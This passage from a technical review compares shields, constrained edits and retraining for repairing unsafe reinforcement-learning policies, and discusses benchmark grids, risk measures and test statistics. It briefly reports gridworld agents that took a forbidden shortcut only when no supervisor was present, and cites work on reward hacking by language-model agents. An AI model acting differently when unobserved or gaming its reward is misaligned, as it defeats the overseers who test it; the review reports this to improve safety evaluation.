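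The total number of violations during training, averaged over five runs, also depended on the task:

| Task | CPO | PPO with multiplier | SEditor | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car reaching goals among hazards | 3,078 | 6,134 | 4,905 | Not tested |
| Small robot, harder course | 4,357 | 16,326 | 5,482 | Not tested |
| Driving around one obstacle | 1,140 | 61,343 | 2,056 | 29 |
| Driving around it and back | 1,439 | 31,280 | 778 | 47 |

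SPICE could not run on the Safety Gymnasium tasks because its model-learning software failed on the robots' distance readings. On the there-and-back driving task, it stayed safe mainly by keeping away from the obstacle, and neither it nor any other method completed the task. Sauer concludes that there is "no obvious winner". That seems right for these methods, but the comparison provides little evidence about shields with a verified model because it included none. Every agent was also trained from scratch, so the results do not show which approach works better on a policy that is already trained.

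### When the shield's assumptions fail

A shield that relies on a wrong model can classify an unsafe action as certainly safe. For example, after the shield has braked the car once and the policy has accelerated again, the car has speed 5 and needs 10 of its 11 free cells to stop. If the brakes fail for a single step, it needs 15 and hits the wall. A policy that had learned to keep braking from the start, with 20 free cells, would survive the same failure with 5 cells to spare. Policies that a shield has to override repeatedly spend much of their time at the edge of what the model allows, where the model's errors do the most damage.

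The designer can build the possible failure into the model, so that the shield always leaves 15 cells at speed 5. The car then drives more slowly than necessary whenever the brakes work. Krasowski and colleagues require the model to cover every possible disturbance, and covering a wider range leaves fewer actions that pass the shield's check.

*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* instead repairs the shield's specification, which pairs assumptions about the environment with requirements on the agent. The paper tested the *Seaquest* shields that failed when oxygen ran out too fast. Suppose the specification's assumptions are that oxygen lasts 100 steps and surfacing takes 30, so the shield lets the submarine stay down for 70. If oxygen actually lasts only 60 steps, the submarine runs out before the shield reacts. Changing the oxygen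 assumption to 60 would make the shield send the submarine up after 30 steps.

Such a repair can make some requirements impossible to meet together. If the submarine must also visit a place 40 steps from the surface, it can no longer get there and back. "Liveness" in the title refers to requirements like this one, that the agent eventually achieve something. A shield that ignored them could stay safe by never letting the submarine dive. Repairing the specification also works only if the false assumption becomes apparent in time. A falling oxygen gauge gives early warning, but a driver may not find out about weak brakes until the car has to stop.

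### Shield, changed policy or both

A shield is the better choice when a single violation would be intolerable, the relevant dynamics are well understood, and the check can run in the time available for each decision. It also suits a policy that somebody else owns or that will keep changing. It requires no retraining and leaves the decisions it accepts unchanged, whereas editing the policy can make other decisions worse, as it did in the block-stacking tasks.

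Changing the policy makes more sense than overriding it if the model is poor or the shield would have to intervene constantly. The shield that Lu and colleagues tested predicted so inaccurately that it made the mountain car fail in many cases where the policy alone had succeeded. A changed policy also needs no extra computing time at run time.

An engineer can also start with a shield and change the policy later. Each override identifies a state and an action that the shield classified as unsafe, so a log of overrides can supply the list of faults that a constrained edit needs. Someone should check the list first, because an over-cautious shield will also have blocked safe actions.

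## What do adjustable grid and game environments test?

An engineer choosing between a shield and a changed policy would like to see both tried on the same unsafe policy. Physical robots are poorly suited to this because accidents are expensive and many conditions vary at once. Researchers therefore make most comparisons in small artificial worlds, such as a grid in which the agent moves from cell to cell. The experimenter decides which states are unsafe, so it is clear whether a run broke the requirement. The experimenter also sets the transition probabilities, and can often compute a policy's risk exactly instead of estimating it from test runs. It is also possible to change one setting while keeping everything else the same.

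Computing a policy's risk exactly is impractical when there are too many states. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes the usual fallback, statistical model checking, which simulates the policy many times and estimates the risk with a margin of error.

Success in these environments proves little about harder tasks, but an algorithm that behaves unsafely in them is unlikely to be safe in the real world. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) therefore calls its grids "minimal safety checks".

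### When is there anything to repair?

The two-route robot has so far had a 0.1 chance of a fall on each move of the short route. Call this chance q. By the same calculation as before, the short route has

return = 10(1 − q)² − 1 − (1 − q) and risk = 1 − (1 − q)²

The long route still returns 4 with no risk. The table also gives the best return from any mixture of the routes within the bound of 0.05. The last column compares this with the best return without a bound.

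| q | Return, short route | Risk, short route | Best return within the bound | Return lost to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7.62 | 0.040 | 7.62 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 7.08 | 0.098 | 5.58 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 6.20 | 0.190 | 4.58 | 1.62 |
| 0.2 | 4.60 | 0.360 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 3.20 | 0.510 | 4.00 | 0 |

The short route's return falls below 4 when q exceeds about 0.241. Above that value, the policy with the highest return takes the long route and is already safe. When q is below about 0.025, even a robot that always takes the short route meets the bound. Return and safety conflict only between these values, and the conflict is greatest when q is about 0.075.

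A robot that still takes the short route when q is 0.3 is badly trained, and more training on the old reward would make it safe. An experiment at that setting would make further training look like a good repair without testing whether it works when the old reward conflicts with safety.

Within the range where they do conflict, changing q mainly causes problems for training with a fixed penalty. The robot switches to the long route at a penalty of about 31.5 per fall when q is 0.05, 11.6 when it is 0.1 and 1.7 when it is 0.2. A penalty of 12, tuned at q = 0.1, is therefore too small to make the robot switch at q = 0.05.

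### Grid size and hazards

A larger grid has more states, which makes any repair that needs the whole model harder to compute. The greedy repair of Pathak and colleagues, for example, ran out of time on a 512 × 512 grid when it recomputed the risks after every change. A larger grid also makes further training harder, because an agent that explores by moving at random rarely reaches a distant goal. Even on grids of at most 10 × 10 cells, Leike and colleagues had to tune two standard algorithms considerably to make them earn high rewards.

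Adding hazards gives a constrained edit more faults to fix and leaves a shield fewer actions to allow. But the location of the hazards can matter more than their number. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) compares training with and without a shield on several slippery grids. The shield made a difference on the "zigzag" grids but hardly any on the "slippery shortcuts" grids. The paper suggests that the pits in the shortcut grids may lie farther from the best paths, so the agents found safe paths without help. Some benchmarks have no hazards. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had to modify an existing set of random problems because it contained no unsafe states.

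Randomly placed hazards can also make the task impossible. *Lever* (2026) uses random 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 grids, and replaces any layout that has no hazard-free path to the exit. This check is enough because moves in those grids always succeed. On a slippery grid, a path can avoid every hazard but still pass through cells where a slip would be fatal, so the experimenter should compute the lowest risk that any policy can achieve.

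Researchers can easily change several settings at once by accident. The test environments in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) range from 81 to about 100,000 states. One game has two versions, with 81 and 900 states, but the larger version also has longer episodes (250 steps instead of 100) and longer training (100,000 steps instead of 25,000). If a method did worse on the larger version, readers couldn't tell whether size was the reason. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) instead uses the same 4 × 4 grid twice and changes only the probability that the agent moves in its chosen direction, from 0.9 to 0.4.

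### Speed and chance on the Racetrack

The speeding car from earlier sections drives on a one-dimensional version of Racetrack, a pencil-and-paper game that became a standard test problem. Gros, Höller and colleagues (2020) describe the full two-dimensional version in *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. A state is the car's position and velocity. At each step, the driver changes each component of the velocity by −1, 0 or 1, which gives nine actions. The car then moves in a straight line and crashes if that line touches a wall. The reward is 100 for reaching the goal and −50 for crashing, and discounting favours fast routes.

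The road is wet, so with probability 0.1 the chosen change in velocity fails and the car keeps its current velocity. Experimenters can turn this off, start the car anywhere on the map, or give it a random initial speed. They can use these options to test two difficulties separately. Speed makes early decisions matter, which is hard for methods that look only one step ahead, and the wet road makes outcomes uncertain.

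Suppose the speeding car has speed 5 and 12 free cells ahead. On a dry road, it can stop in 10 cells. On the wet road, it crashes if braking fails even once at speed 5, 4 or 3, and even a perfect driver has a risk of crashing of about 0.29.

The brakes could also fail at every step, so on a wet track with bends, a car at the start is certain to avoid a crash only if it stays parked. Setting off then counts as a fault, so methods based on faults need either the dry version or the definition of a fault that uses a risk bound.

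Racetrack is also a hard test for imitation learning. Gros and colleagues trained some agents by reinforcement learning and others to copy a planner that minimised the number of steps. The imitators drove more dangerously, although the decisions they copied were optimal. The fastest routes pass very close to walls, so a small copying error can cause a crash. Part of the difference may come from the objectives, since only the reinforcement-learning agents were penalised for crashes. Corrections used to repair a policy should therefore leave some room for error.

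### Opponents and hidden information in Pac-Man

In Pac-Man, the player collects food in a maze while avoiding ghosts. In the 7 × 7 maze of *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the player and two ghosts can each be in 49 places, which gives 49³ = 117,649 states. Each additional ghost multiplies this number by 49, so a third would raise it to about 5.8 million. Goodall and Belardinelli use a smaller game with one ghost, which has 8,124 states because each state also includes the directions the player and ghost are facing. Their ghost chases the player along the shortest path but picks a random action with probability 0.6.

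Food adds to the problem because each piece is either still there or gone, so twenty pieces multiply the number of states by about a million. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) avoid this by building a separate model for safety, which contains the maze, the positions of the player and ghosts, and whose turn it is. It leaves out food because food doesn't affect whether a ghost catches the player. In their experiments, this model was at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full one.

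The method first learns how the ghosts move from observations in small mazes. The shield then computes the lowest risk attainable after each action and compares it with the risk of the safest action available. With the parameter δ set to 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action has a risk of 0.02, the shield allows 0.04 and blocks 0.05. This rule always permits at least one action, whereas a fixed limit would block every action if all of them exceeded it.

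Adding ghosts therefore makes the task harder for shields and for methods that adjust action probabilities in a known model. A repair that also has to preserve the return must account for the food, which a shield can ignore.

Hidden information creates a different difficulty. In a version of the game in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023), nobody has modelled the ghosts' behaviour, and the player has 12 sensors that detect ghosts one or two moves away. The shield looks two steps ahead and assumes that a ghost may move to any neighbouring cell, but it can't respond to a ghost that the sensors miss.

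Imitation can also fail when the corrector uses information the policy lacks. For example, a corrector that sees the whole maze might turn left or right depending on where a distant ghost is. If the policy's sensors give the same reading in both cases, the policy cannot learn when to make each turn. The fair choice is to limit the corrector to the policy's sensors, or at least to state what other information it uses.

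### Rewards that conflict with safety

Leike and colleagues designed their grids around this conflict. In most of them, the agent moves one cell at a time, loses 1 point per step, earns 50 for reaching the goal and has at most 100 steps. Each environment also has a performance function, a second score that is hidden from the agent and reflects what the designers really want.

In one grid, a box blocks the direct path. The agent can push it into a corner, where it gets stuck, or take a longer path that leaves the box movable. The visible reward doesn't depend on where the box ends up, but the hidden score falls by 10 if the box is left in a corner and by 5 if it is left against a wall. Two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, earned high rewards here but did not account for whether the box could be moved back.

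In another grid, a supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent loses 30 points for stepping on a shortcut only when the supervisor is there. The hidden score deducts the 30 points either way. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. This is a problem for every repair method that starts from counterexamples, because an engineer who tests the policy only under supervision will find none and conclude that there is nothing to repair.

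A third grid has a bridge across a lake of lava. After training the agents, the experimenters moved the bridge by one cell. The average return in the new layout was −78.5 for A2C and −72.5 for Rainbow, and some agents walked straight into the lava.

Repair methods need a safety requirement, so someone has to supply the rule missing from the first two grids. Leike and colleagues warn that training on the hidden score would not count as progress, because that score is specific to one grid. If one repair method were told "keep the box out of corners" and another were given only the visible reward, the comparison would measure the difference in instructions rather than the difference between the methods.

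A conflict can also come from chance, as with the two-route robot. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an environment with the same structure, in which one route is safe and the other earns more reward but risks a slip at every step.

### A suite with adjustable settings

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) introduces MiniGridSafe, which offers many of these settings in one place. It extends MiniGrid, a popular library of grid environments. Users can add slippery tiles and choose where the tiles send the agent, or make actions "sticky", so that the agent sometimes repeats a move. They can also add other characters and give each a list of tasks, such as going to a cell, moving at random or following the agent.

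The software translates each grid into a model that a model checker can read. It treats any other characters as doing whatever is worst for the agent, even if they actually follow a fixed patrol. This makes the guarantee stronger, but the shield may block moves that are safe in practice.

In one demonstration, the agent crosses tiles beside lava and slips north or south with probability 0.1. Pranger and Könighofer trained some agents without a shield and others with shields that allowed a risk of 0.01 or 0.001, and averaged five runs of each. The shielded agents earned high rewards early and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agents eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training. In the other demonstration, an adversary patrols the grid. Agents with a shield that allowed no risk soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded ones never learned to avoid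 the adversary effectively.

These experiments favour shields in one respect, because the software generates the shield's model from the environment itself. The model therefore has the correct slip probability, whereas an engineer's model of a real robot may be wrong. An experimenter could test a shield with an incorrect model by generating the model for a slip probability of 0.1 and then running the agent at 0.2. The software also must list every state to compute a shield, which limits it to small grids.

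Two environments with the same slip probability can differ in difficulty. A slip ends the episode for the two-route robot, moves the agent sideways in the lava grid and leaves the velocity unchanged on the Racetrack. The slip probability may also be uncertain. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses a 10 × 10 grid with ten obstacles, where some actions have a range of possible slip probabilities. Such a grid could test whether a repair still works at the worst value in the range.

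### Reporting goals and violations together

A policy that never moves has no violations, so a violation rate alone can make a useless policy look good. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, report both the probability of reaching the goal and the probability of entering an unsafe cell. In their 5 × 5 grid, the agent must get from the middle of one side to the middle of the opposite side, with three unsafe cells blocking the direct path. The shortest safe path takes eight moves.

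At each step, the agent chooses a direction and one of two modes. In Normal mode, it moves as intended with probability 0.7. In Shield mode, this probability is 0.6, but the environment cancels any move into an unsafe cell.

Lin and colleagues trained each of three methods for 150,000 steps with the same 100 random seeds (numbers that fix the sequence of random events). They then switched off exploration and calculated the exact probabilities that each policy would reach the goal or enter an unsafe cell within 60 decisions. The remaining probability is the chance that the agent does neither. Their own method had a violation probability of exactly zero and a substantial probability of reaching the goal. The two alternatives, RCRL and RESPO, reached the goal less often and had high violation probabilities.

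A policy can reach the goal with zero risk only by using Shield mode when it passes the row of unsafe cells. The agent has to go around one end of the row, where the free cell borders an unsafe one. In Normal mode, an agent trying to move on from that cell succeeds with probability 0.7 and slips into the unsafe cell with probability 0.1. If it kept trying, at least one crossing in eight would end in a violation.

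All three methods could choose that mode, so the comparison tests whether they learn to use it but provides little evidence about agents without such protection. The alternatives discounted future costs, while the new method optimised a long-run average, so the difference in results may partly reflect the objectives. All the agents learned from scratch, but the same two probabilities would be just as useful for comparing repairs.

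### Where the unsafe policy comes from

A repair experiment needs a policy that works but is unsafe, and experimenters usually have to make one. The way they make it can bias the comparison towards one repair method.

| How the policy became unsafe | Repair it may favour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The reward omitted the hazard | Further training with a penalty | The penalty supplies what was missing |
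| Training stopped too early | Any further training | More training on the old reward might have been enough |
| Someone altered a few decisions in a good policy | Constrained edits | The mistakes are isolated, and undoing them restores the original |
| The environment changed after training | Methods that receive the new model | The others have to discover the change |
| Someone wrote a crude rule by hand | Methods that make large changes | There are few skills to lose |

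*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses a handwritten baseline policy on an 8 × 8 frozen lake. The policy moves down or right with equal probability, even when a hole is in the way. Such a policy is a convenient starting point for improvement, but it can't be used to test whether a repair preserves learned behaviour.

Mutation testing is a more systematic way to produce bad policies. Software engineers use it to evaluate tests, by inserting small errors into a program and checking whether the tests detect them. In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) apply it to reinforcement learning with errors that developers really make. They examined 2,787 posts from programming forums and software projects, and found mistakes such as a poorly designed reward, too few training episodes and always starting from the same state. From these they derived 15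 kinds of mutation and implemented eight.

Thomas and colleagues used the mutated agents to compare methods of generating tests, not methods of repair. The agents could also serve as starting policies for repair, but someone would have to check that each one is unsafe, since a mutation may only lower the return. Each mutation also needs several training runs, because training is so sensitive to chance that one bad run doesn't prove the mutation caused the problem. Earlier tools instead damage a finished policy, for example by changing its stored action values or removing a neuron. This damage may differ greatly from what a flawed reward produces.

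Malfunctions during a run can also cause unsafe behaviour. In *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*, Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026) ran trained policies in seven standard environments, including Frozen Lake, and sometimes replaced the chosen action with a different one. They varied the type and probability of the malfunction and published up to 10,000 recorded runs per environment for testing methods that diagnose the cause. The policy is unchanged in these runs, so the malfunction counts as a change in the environment. Repairing the policy would mean finding actions that work despite the malfunction, but sometimes fixing the machine is the better solution.

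### A fair comparison

Every method should repair the same set of policies, including ones that became unsafe in different ways. The comparison should also include the unrepaired policy and a copy trained further on the old reward. If that copy also becomes safe, the comparison does not show that the repair methods were needed.

Repair methods need different information, so an experimenter cannot simply give them all the same files. A method given the exact transition probabilities has an advantage over one that must learn by trial and error. One solution is to allow each method 100,000 simulated steps and have the model-based repair estimate the probabilities from those steps. A second comparison, using the exact model, would show how much knowing the probabilities helps. The comparison should also count the work of producing corrections, tuning, and verifying the result.

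The methods must be set to the same level of safety, which is difficult because their safety settings are defined differently. In one of their experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli required their own method to stay safe with probability at least 0.975 and gave two constrained-training methods a cost limit of 0.025. A third comparison method had a penalty weight of 10, and a fourth had a limit of 0.0001 per step. The 0.975 probability and the 0.025 cost limit correspond closely, but the other two settings have no obvious equivalent. For the two-route robot, a penalty of 10 would not reduce the risk. It is fairer to run such methods at several settings and compare the results at equal risk.

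A comparison should also test every method on the same random layouts. *Lever* generates one layout per seed and reuses it for every version of the reward, so a difference between versions can't come from an unusually easy map. The results should include every seed. Leike and colleagues trained each agent 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C sometimes failed to learn. Discarding runs makes typical learning easier to see, but in a comparison of repairs it could remove those that ended in an unsafe policy.

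Finally, some settings should be held out of tuning. An experimenter could tune every method on the two-route task at q = 0.1, then test it at 0.05 and 0.2. A fixed penalty of 12 would be too small at 0.05 and larger than necessary at 0.2. Agents built on language models may know a public environment from their training data, even if it wasn't used for tuning. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore gives its agents only the grid, their own identity and the available actions, so they must explore instead of recalling the rules of a well-known test.

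## Which measurements show that a repair worked?

It takes more than one measurement to tell whether a repair is safe, useful and achievable with reasonable resources. The table lists the main ones, where π is the original policy, π′ is the repaired policy and J is the average return.

| Measurement | Formula | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, before and after | P(the agent ever enters an unsafe state), under π and under π′ | Whether the agent still does its job |
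| Expected cost | E[Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ)] under π′ | A few very costly runs behind a low average |
| Goal probability | P(the agent reaches the goal) under π′ | How long the agent takes |
| Return retained | J(π′) / J(π), or the loss J(π) − J(π′) | Whether safety made the loss unavoidable |
| Decisions changed | Number of states where π′(s) ≠ π(s) | How much each decision matters |
| Probability moved | Half the sum of the absolute changes in a state's action probabilities | How often the agent visits that state |
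| Faults fixed beyond those supplied | Unsafe share after patching only the listed faults, minus unsafe share after the repair | New faults that cancel out some of the gain |
| Regression rate | Cases that π passes and π′ fails, divided by cases that π passes | How serious each regression is |
| Cost of the repair | Computing time, environment steps and human labels, listed separately | Failed attempts and tuning |

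### Two repairs of the same robot

The two-route robot's trained policy takes the short route with probability 0.9. One repair always takes the long route. Another takes the short route with probability 0.263, the highest probability that a risk bound of 0.05 allows.

| | Original | Always the long route | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.171 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Goal probability | 0.829 | 1 | 0.95 |
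| Return | 5.98 | 4.00 | 4.58 |
| Probability moved | – | 0.90 | 0.637 |

Both repairs meet a bound of 0.05, and the mixture has the higher return and the smaller distance. Only the long route meets a bound of 0. The ranking can also change if the owner sets a penalty per fall instead of a bound. With a penalty of 12 points per fall, the mixture scores 4.58 − 0.05 × 12 = 3.98, slightly less than the long route's 4. The long route also ranks first if only arrivals count, because it always reaches the goal. Both repairs improve on the original by that measure, although their returns are lower.

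The long route retains 67 per cent of the original return and the mixture retains 77 per cent. These figures depend on where zero is on the reward scale. If the robot received 10 extra points at the start of every episode, its best decisions would stay the same, but the figures would become 88 and 91 per cent. If it lost 6 points instead, the original return would be −0.02 and the repairs would return −2 and −1.42. The long route would then score 10,000 per cent and the mixture 7,100 per cent, even though the long route has the lower return.

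It is safer to report the loss in points and compare it with the smallest loss that the requirement allows. The long route loses 1.98 points. The best repair under a bound of 0.05 loses 1.40, so 0.58 of the long route's loss was avoidable under that bound, whereas none of it was avoidable under a bound of 0. In larger tasks, the best safe return may be unknown, but a policy trained from scratch under the same requirement can serve as a reference.

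Measures of repair distance can disagree as well. If we count only changes to the most probable action, both repairs change one decision and look equally close to the original. Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(π′, π) = Σₐ π′(a | s) · log [π′(a | s) / π(a | s)]

This gives 2.30 for the long route and 1.15 for the mixture. With the two policies swapped, the mixture scores 0.91 and the long route scores infinity, because the long-route repair never takes a route that the original took. A paper that uses this measure therefore has to state the direction and how it weights the states, since a hundred changed decisions in states that the agent never visits may matter less than one at the start.

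### Unlisted faults and regressions

A repair may fix every listed fault but leave many similar ones. The penalty trees that Cascioli and colleagues tested are a useful baseline because they change only the listed decisions. On a small icy one-way truck task with parking, the original policy was unsafe from 99.6 per cent of the starts. Penalty trees for the 27 listed faults reduced this to 28.7 per cent, and leaf edits for the same faults reduced it to 0. The 28.7-point difference came from decisions that were not on the list.

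This measure counts a starting state as unsafe if any run from it can fail, however unlikely that run is. The two-route robot has only one starting state, so it would score 100 per cent unsafe both before the repair and with the mixture, even though the mixture cuts its risk from 0.171 to 0.05. In tasks where Cascioli and colleagues had to rely on 100 sampled runs per starting state, a state with a 1 per cent risk would be counted as safe 37 per cent of the time.

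Evaluations need to count regressions, meaning starting states that succeeded before the repair and fail after it, separately from repaired states. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on ISAR, requires that no successful starting state becomes a failing one, and maximises the number of repaired states under that condition. On mountain car, ISAR repaired 123 of the 523 failing regions and lost none of the 366 verified ones. The same random search without this protection repaired 189 and lost 29. The unprotected search therefore has the higher net count, 160 against 123, even though it violates the condition.

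A "lost" region is one that the verifier can no longer prove safe, though the policy may still be safe there. On the underwater task, the unprotected search lost nine verified regions and repaired 730 failing ones. The number of failing regions also fell by 730, from 896 to 166, so tests found no new failing regions. On mountain car, the search repaired 189 regions, but the number of failing regions fell by only 160, so 29 regions had begun to fail.

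If outcomes are random, a single run per case can't identify a regression. When we run the unrepaired two-route robot twice, it succeeds the first time and falls the second with probability 0.829 × 0.171 = 0.142, so an unchanged policy would seem to have regressed in 14 per cent of all cases. The experimenter can reduce this problem by giving both policies the same random events, or by estimating each policy's success rate from many runs per start.

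### How many test runs does a claim need?

If the true risk is r, then n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest risk that a clean record leaves open at 95 per cent confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

So 300 runs without a failure support the claim that the risk of failure is below about 1 per cent. Supporting a bound of 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 such runs. A single failure raises the number of runs needed for the 1 per cent claim from 299 to 473. The tester must choose the number of runs beforehand instead of continuing until the result looks good.

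A repair that uses its whole risk allowance is almost impossible to confirm in this way. The mixture's risk is exactly 0.05, so a valid test at 95 per cent confidence will conclude that the risk is below 0.05 at most one time in twenty, however many runs it uses. If the robot took the short route less often and had a risk of 0.03, about 630 runs would give an 80 per cent chance of confirming that the risk is below 0.05, but its return would fall from 4.58 to 4.35.

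The test runs must also be new. Suppose a repair loop produces 20 policies, each with a 1 per cent risk of failure per run, and tests each one with 300 runs. The chance that at least one policy passes without a failure is 63 per cent, and the engineer will deploy that one. A similar problem affects the regions that ISAR repaired. If 100 fresh samples from a region produced no failures, about 3 per cent of the region could still lead to failure. But the published algorithm uses the same 100 samples to guide the repair and to decide whether it succeeded, so we can't infer even that limit.

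### Exact, random and search-based testing

Model checking avoids sampling error if the model is correct and small enough to check. Verifiers for neural networks usually check something narrower, whether a property holds for every input in a set. They either prove that it does or find a counterexample (Landers and Doryab, 2023, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*). In a common kind of network, exact methods treat each unit as two cases, on and off, so the number of combinations can double with every unit.

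Faster methods track only the range of each value and can lose information. If x lies between 0 and 1, range arithmetic places x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. These methods may therefore fail to prove that a safe policy is safe. Both problems are worse for an agent, which uses its network at every step, than for a network that answers once.

Random testing draws starting states and outcomes with the probabilities expected in deployment, so the share of failed runs directly estimates the risk. It is inefficient when failures are rare. Search-based testing instead focuses on cases that seem likely to fail.

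STARLA, introduced by Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, is an example. It starts with randomly generated episodes and uses a genetic algorithm to create new ones. The algorithm favours episodes that have a low reward, that a classifier predicts will fail, or in which the policy's choice of actions was uncertain. It joins the beginning of one episode to the end of another at states with similar action values under the policy, and occasionally alters a state. Finally, STARLA runs the most promising episodes to check that the policy can produce them.

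The researchers gave STARLA and random testing the same number of episodes. A failure meant the cart left its track in Cart-Pole or the car crossed the left edge in Mountain Car.

| Task | Episodes | Failures, STARLA | Failures, random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 |
| Mountain car | 4,448 | 657 | 591 |

On Cart-Pole, random testing gave a failure rate of 33 per cent, and STARLA gave 41 per cent. A second comparison, with 5,441 episodes, used the same policy but left out STARLA's random starting episodes. STARLA's rate rose to 44 per cent, while the rate from random testing stayed at 33 per cent.

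STARLA's advantage is modest here because these policies fail so often. Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that random testing might outperform STARLA when simulation is fast, because it can then run many more episodes. Some of the failures STARLA found may also be artificial. If the policy departed from the planned episode during the final check, the researchers showed it the planned state instead of the real one. They argue that real sensors are imperfect too, but the policy might not have failed with accurate observations.

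### Why failures found by search do not estimate risk

Risk weights each case by how often it occurs, whereas a search chooses cases that are likely to expose a failure. Suppose a robot starts from one of 1,000 equally likely positions and always fails from ten of them, so its risk is 0.01. If a search finds these ten and runs half its tests from them, half its tests will fail. A repair that fixes five of the ten halves the risk, but the search can then run half its tests from the remaining five, and half its tests will still fail. One could estimate the risk from the search's results by reweighting the cases, but this requires knowing how likely the search was to pick each one.

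*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five search methods with random testing. One of the policies controlled a two-legged walking robot, which fell in 1.6 per cent of 1,000 random cases. Depending on the method, 1.0 to 5.6 per cent of tests exposed a fall.

They then fine-tuned the policy on the falls that each method had found. After the repair based on QDFuzz, a method that looks for varied failures, a new 12-hour QDFuzz search found 41.5 per cent fewer falls. On the 1,000 random cases, however, the repair fixed 12 of the 16 original failures and caused 15 new ones, raising the failure rate from 1.6 to 1.9 per cent. That difference is too small to show that the policy got worse, since a fair coin tossed 27 times would split at least that unevenly about 70 per cent of the time.

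Other tests of the same policy found more falls after the repair than before, although QDFuzz's results alone would have made the repair look like a clear success. Twelve hours of random testing found 15 per cent more falls. With over 4,000 falls both before and after the repair, chance is unlikely to explain the increase if the number of tests was similar. MDPFuzz, a faster search method, found 31 per cent more.

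After a repair based on falls found by SeqDivFuzz, another of the six testers, all six found fewer falls, with reductions of between 2 and 80 per cent. This is better evidence of improvement, because the repair used no falls from the other five. Search is still a good source of counterexamples, but a tester that helped to make a repair shouldn't be the only one used to evaluate it.

Testers also need a rule for which failures count. Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if a second, more reliable policy succeeded in the same case. This excludes impossible tasks, but also solvable tasks that both policies fail. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* describes a broader rule, under which a policy has a bug if another policy does better. Papers that use different rules can report different numbers of failures for the same policy.

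### Variation between training runs

Most repairs that involve training depend on chance, so repeating one with a different random seed produces a different policy. Even thousands of test runs on one repaired policy are therefore little help in predicting whether the method's next policy will be safe. If a method yields five safe policies out of five, then at 95 per cent confidence as many as 45 per cent of its repairs could still be unsafe. With 20 safe policies out of 20, that upper limit is 14 per cent.

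Averages over seeds can also mislead. Four repaired policies with a risk of 0 and one with a risk of 0.25 have an average risk of 0.05, but an engineer who picks one at random has a one-in-five chance of deploying a policy whose risk is five times the bound. Papers should therefore report both the share of repaired policies that meet the requirement and the worst result.

Test results also vary between runs. Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed (2026) reviewed 49 studies in *Testing reinforcement learning systems* and named inconsistent fault detection, caused by randomness, as one of four key challenges. When Kang and colleagues ran each search five times in a driving simulator, the standard deviation of the number of crashes QDFuzz found was 68 per cent of the average. They don't report the spread of their repair results for the walking robot, so part of the difference between the search methods may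 be luck.

### Trade-off curves and averages

Many repair methods have a setting that makes them more or less cautious, such as a risk bound or a penalty. Running a method at several settings and plotting return against risk shows what each reduction in risk costs. For the two-route robot, all the possible policies lie on a straight line:

return = 4 + 11.58 × risk, for a risk between 0 and 0.19

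A repair with a risk of 0.05 and a return of 4.3 would lie below this line, so the engineer could have had more return for the same risk. If the robot then discovers the third route, which is safe and returns 5, the line starts at 5 instead of 4, and a policy that mixes the short and third routes can return 5.32 at a risk of 0.05. Both earlier repairs are now poor choices, even though their risks and returns are the same as before.

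If the curves of two methods cross, one method is better for strict requirements and the other for loose ones. A single score, such as return minus 10 times the risk, doesn't show this because it gives risk the same weight for every reader. Cascioli and colleagues plot a related curve by fixing only some of the listed faults. On average, the share of unsafe starts tended to fall as they fixed more faults, but the share of runs that reached the goal showed no clear trend because it changed in different ways across tasks.

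The same study shows that an average over environments can hide large differences between them. Across the 19 repaired policies in its main table, the average share of runs that reached the goal rose from 56.4 to 62.2 per cent. Nearly all of that gain comes from the large one-way truck task. Without it, the average rises only from 59.5 to 60.2 per cent. The average also hides the losses in the block-stacking tasks. Average returns are even harder to interpret, because each environment has its own reward scale and the one with the largest numbers dominates the average.

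### Counting the cost

Changing the policy often takes only a small part of the total time. For the underwater vehicle, ISAR needed seven rounds of random search at about three minutes each. Verifying a region took 233 seconds on average, so checking all 2,000 regions before and after the repair took about 260 hours of processor time, which Lu and colleagues spread over many processors. Each repair of the walking robot required 12 hours of search before fine-tuning.

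Environment steps and human labels need their own figures because the time and effort they require vary so much. A million steps may be easy to run in a simulator and impossible on a physical robot. A label may take a volunteer two seconds or an expert an hour, so the number of labels means little unless readers also know who provided them and how long it took.

The following table can be applied to any repair paper.

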